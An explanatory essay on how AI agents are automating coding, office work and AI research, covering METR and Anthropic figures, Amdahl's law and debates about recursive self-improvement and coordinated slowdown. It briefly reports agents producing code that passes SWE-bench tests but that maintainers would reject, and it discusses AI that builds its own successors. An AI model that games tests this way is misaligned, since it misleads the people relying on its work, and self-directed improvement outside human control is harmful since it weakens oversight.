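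In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes it asked them to review, even though the changes had all passed the automated tests in SWE-bench. The agents that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Even a well-run trial is hard to interpret when developers work with several agents at once, as Douglas does. If a developer supervises four agents for an hour and each completes one task, each task takes an hour from start to finish but only fifteen minutes of the developer's time. METR found that some participants were already working this way, and that its method of timing one task after another could not measure their gains properly.

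## From automated coding to other work and faster AI research

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Douglas posted several times about what happens once agents write most code. Taken together, the posts suggest that agents will take over coding first, then other work on computers and a growing part of AI research, while physical work lags behind. He never presented this on X as a single argument, and one stage does not necessarily lead to the next. An agent that programs very well can still be bad at accounting, and a laboratory that writes code faster may still wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

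The part about coding is the best supported. The evidence includes the rise in Claude Code's share of public commits and Douglas's own account from August 2026, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation. He said that eighteen months earlier he had typed nearly every line of code himself, but that he could now leave a model alone with one or two days of work, and it felt like having a junior colleague.

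### From code to office work

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which lets people who don't program give Claude access to their documents and assign it office tasks. On 13 January Douglas wrote that engineers were running several Claude Code sessions at once, and that "soon this will be true for everything else", without giving a date. He presumably meant other work on a computer, since three weeks later he described physical work as lagging.

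The reasoning is presumably that much office work consists of finding files, changing them and checking the result. An agent that does this for a program could do it for a budget or a contract, though the argument is weakest on the checking step.

*Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds* (2025), an essay Douglas had praised in December, explains the difficulty well. Ivan Zhao, who wrote it and runs the software company Notion, compares AI to steel, which let builders go far higher than they could with older materials. Organisations have trouble growing because people spend more and more time keeping each other informed, and Zhao thinks AI could do that work by keeping track of the context. He also explains why programmers benefited first. Their files and tools are mostly in one place, and tests show whether code works. But the information behind an office decision is spread over many programs and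 people's memories, and no test can tell a good strategy from a bad one. Notion sells AI tools for this kind of work, so Zhao has an interest in the comparison.

Douglas was more measured in his February interview than in the Cowork post. He called Claude "quite capable" at Excel but "not perfect there yet", according to TBPN Digest. He also considered the unrecorded expertise behind a company's documents more valuable than the documents themselves, and expected models to pick it up from colleagues, much as an intern does.

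### The Goodhart singularity

The fullest argument against a quick spread is Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), and the missing record of how people work is central to it. Reed argues that automating AI research will not soon produce a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed was disputing a common view in the industry, not replying to Douglas.

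Reed's premise is that models become good at what they practise. Mechanize, which builds RL training environments, describes an engineer spending about a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure. Developers would have little need for such piecemeal work if skills transferred easily between tasks.

Code is also unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas the text available for most other jobs is description and advice. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion without playing it very well, because its training rewarded plausible advice rather than winning. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to a start-up's second large round of investment. Even a learning algorithm a hundred times more efficient wouldn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.

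Developers could try to simulate the missing experience, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. First, an AI researcher shut inside a data centre could not tell whether a better score meant better skill. Reed's example is the code that passes SWE-bench's tests but that maintainers would reject. Second, Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that much of what a business needs to know is what people will choose, and that this information doesn't exist until they choose.

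Reed argues that a model that learned continuously on the job would not avoid these difficulties, because its designers would still need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked.

Reed admits that part of the argument is a guess and warns readers about "bombastic claims". The weakest part is the assumption that RL generalises so poorly between tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a lasting gap between training environments and real work as the most likely technical reason for slow progress. But he thought such a gap unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice.

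Reed and Douglas also agree more than they seem to. Both think that models have to learn much of their work among the people who do it, and Cowork could be a way to put models in those workplaces. Reed's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the idea of a breakthrough inside a sealed data centre than to a company with many customers. Those customers still have to give the agents access and agree to share what the agents learn, which will take time, and some will refuse.

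### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because procedures and responsibilities change more slowly than software. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, agents could "soon" do a task in a demonstration, but most offices could take longer to use them for it.

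Douglas accepts some of this. He said in February that organisations don't know how to use the models, and that a business can hardly be expected to revise its strategy over a holiday break because a new model has come out. He suggested sending engineers into companies to help. Zhao's essay also gives a historical reason for delay. Factory owners who replaced the waterwheel with a steam engine gained little until they redesigned the rest of the factory.

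Douglas differs on how much adjustment is necessary. He wants agents to use the tools employees already have and to communicate as colleagues do, which would spare a company from reorganising itself around new software. That could make it much easier to start using agents. Someone would still have to decide who checks the agents' work and who answers for their mistakes, and in fields such as medicine or law those decisions can take longer than installing software.

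### Claude and the pace of AI research

In February 2026 Douglas wrote "100% agree" about *As Rocks May Think*, an essay by the robotics researcher Eric Jang. Jang concluded that automated research would soon become routine at AI laboratories and that demand for inference compute would become enormous. Automation would raise demand because a laboratory can start hundreds of agents in an evening, which use chips also needed to serve paying customers and run the experiments the agents propose. That same month, Douglas called chips the near-term constraint and wondered where the industry would put a terawatt of capacity if it wanted that much in four years. A terawatt is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

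On 4 June he posted about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It is about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that the point may never come. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's forecasts, was among those who replied on X.

Three figures attracted most of the attention. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The length of task that models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

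The code figures are less informative about the engineers than they seem. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers are probably not typing more than before, though. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated files and that its tracking misses some of Claude's work. It also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code and not their value.

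METR measures task length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's examples are Claude Opus 3 at four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours a year after that. From four minutes to ninety is about 4.5 doublings, and from ninety minutes to twelve hours is three. These examples show very fast growth but no acceleration, so the evidence for a faster trend has to come from METR's larger set of models. In February, Douglas added the sensible caveat that office workers almost never spend six hours on one task without switching to something else.

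In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true factor of four would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

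Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic itself cites, shows why large gains in coding can shrink on the way to research:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how much faster that part becomes. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster, the researcher is only about 1.8 times faster overall. Instant coding would make the researcher twice as fast. For an eightfold speed-up in coding to make the researcher four times faster, coding must have taken 86% of the time. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point when he told Patel that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes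 it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Better evidence on the speed of research came in November from METR, whose work is described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

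Engineers each produce eight times as much code, staff estimate that their output has risen perhaps fourfold, and models improve about twice as fast. These figures cover different periods and measure different things, but the gains shrink from one to the next, as Amdahl's law would predict. A doubling is still a very large effect, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

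Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was not surprised but noticed that many specialists were. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Douglas's confidence in February about this stage of the prediction has held up better than the doubts.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to look best on such tasks. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026)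 points to those redactions and to Anthropic's approaching stock-market listing, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The question is fair because Anthropic's staff still choose the problems and judge the results.

### Can a model choose what to work on?

Whether they will have to keep doing so depends on what researchers call taste, which means knowing which problems are worth the time and when to give up on an idea. To test a small part of this, Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But in 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of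 the time.

Anthropic's more impressive result came from agents studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does on its own and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

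Epoch AI got a much less favorable result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. By Epoch AI's measure, one model reached 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Both could run experiments but didn't find the idea behind the human method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The gain was measurable, so the lack of a clear score can't fully explain the failure.

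Epoch AI's result doesn't contradict METR's estimate, since METR studied people and models working together, and Epoch AI tested models alone on one problem. How much the result matters depends on how often progress needs a new idea. Anthropic argues that such ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with poor research taste can still speed up research a great deal. They would be less useful once current methods stop improving, which the S-shaped curves for RL suggest eventually happens to any one method.

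Past forecasts are a reason not to give today's failures too much weight. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little of AI.

That does little to answer Reed, because forecasters can underestimate progress on tasks with checkable answers and still be right to expect slow progress elsewhere. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Douglas is not one of those leaders, but he has the same information and some of the same incentives.

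### Why physical work falls behind

Douglas gave his fullest account of physical work in the February interview, where he described a "software-only singularity", a phase in which models far outperform people at digital tasks but remain limited at physical ones. Other writers use the phrase more narrowly, for software progress that feeds on itself without extra chips. In Douglas's version, software, chip design and AI training all speed up, but biology and materials science then hit a bottleneck because robots lack the dexterity to handle samples.

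Amdahl's law applies here too. If a project spends 20% of its time on analysis and 80% in the laboratory, instant analysis makes it only 1.25 times faster. But a good model could also choose better experiments, and a project that needs half as many would speed up far more.

Douglas studied robotics at university, but he thinks the direct path to AGI runs through coding, AI research and general science rather than robots. He thinks world models, which generate simulated environments, might let robots train in simulation instead of having people guide them by remote control, as often happens now. Reed's objection also applies here, since a robot can become good at the simulation and still drop the test tube.

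Anthropic suggested in June that robotics might follow quickly once AI can improve itself, which would make the lag short. It added that no amount of intelligence can reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting decades. By August, a shortage of good laboratories looked like a more immediate limit. In the interview with Joe Lonsdale that Huxiu translated, one of the two Anthropic researchers called biology the most exciting field for the next 6 to 24 months, and worried more about having enough of these laboratories than about whether the models would be capable enough.

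### The Lonsdale interview and slowing down

Douglas posted that interview on 2 October 2026 and asked, "Did we answer them well?" He and Nicholas Marwell had recorded it with Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir. Lonsdale complained about Anthropic's press staff, and the replies were mixed.

Asked whether the United States would slow down if China did not, Douglas said there was no acceptable scenario in which the United States slowed down alone. Any slowdown would have to be fully coordinated, with each side able to trust the others to comply. This is close to Anthropic's position in June, when it said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The company also acknowledged that this would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and earlier systems of arms control took decades to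 build. With research moving at twice its former pace, a condition that takes decades to meet would in practice rule out a slowdown.

METR's work at Anthropic is a small precedent for outside inspection. METR saw confidential data on training compute and unreleased models, and published its conclusions without revealing the details to competitors. But Anthropic invited METR, and an inspector would need the same access to companies with something to hide.

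Marwell said that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, can copy the current frontier but can't move beyond it. Marwell added that copying could destroy the incentive to pay for training runs that may one day cost $10 billion or even $1 trillion. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too. Douglas's fear that China would carry on therefore applies most to developers that can pay for their own research and make their own discoveries.
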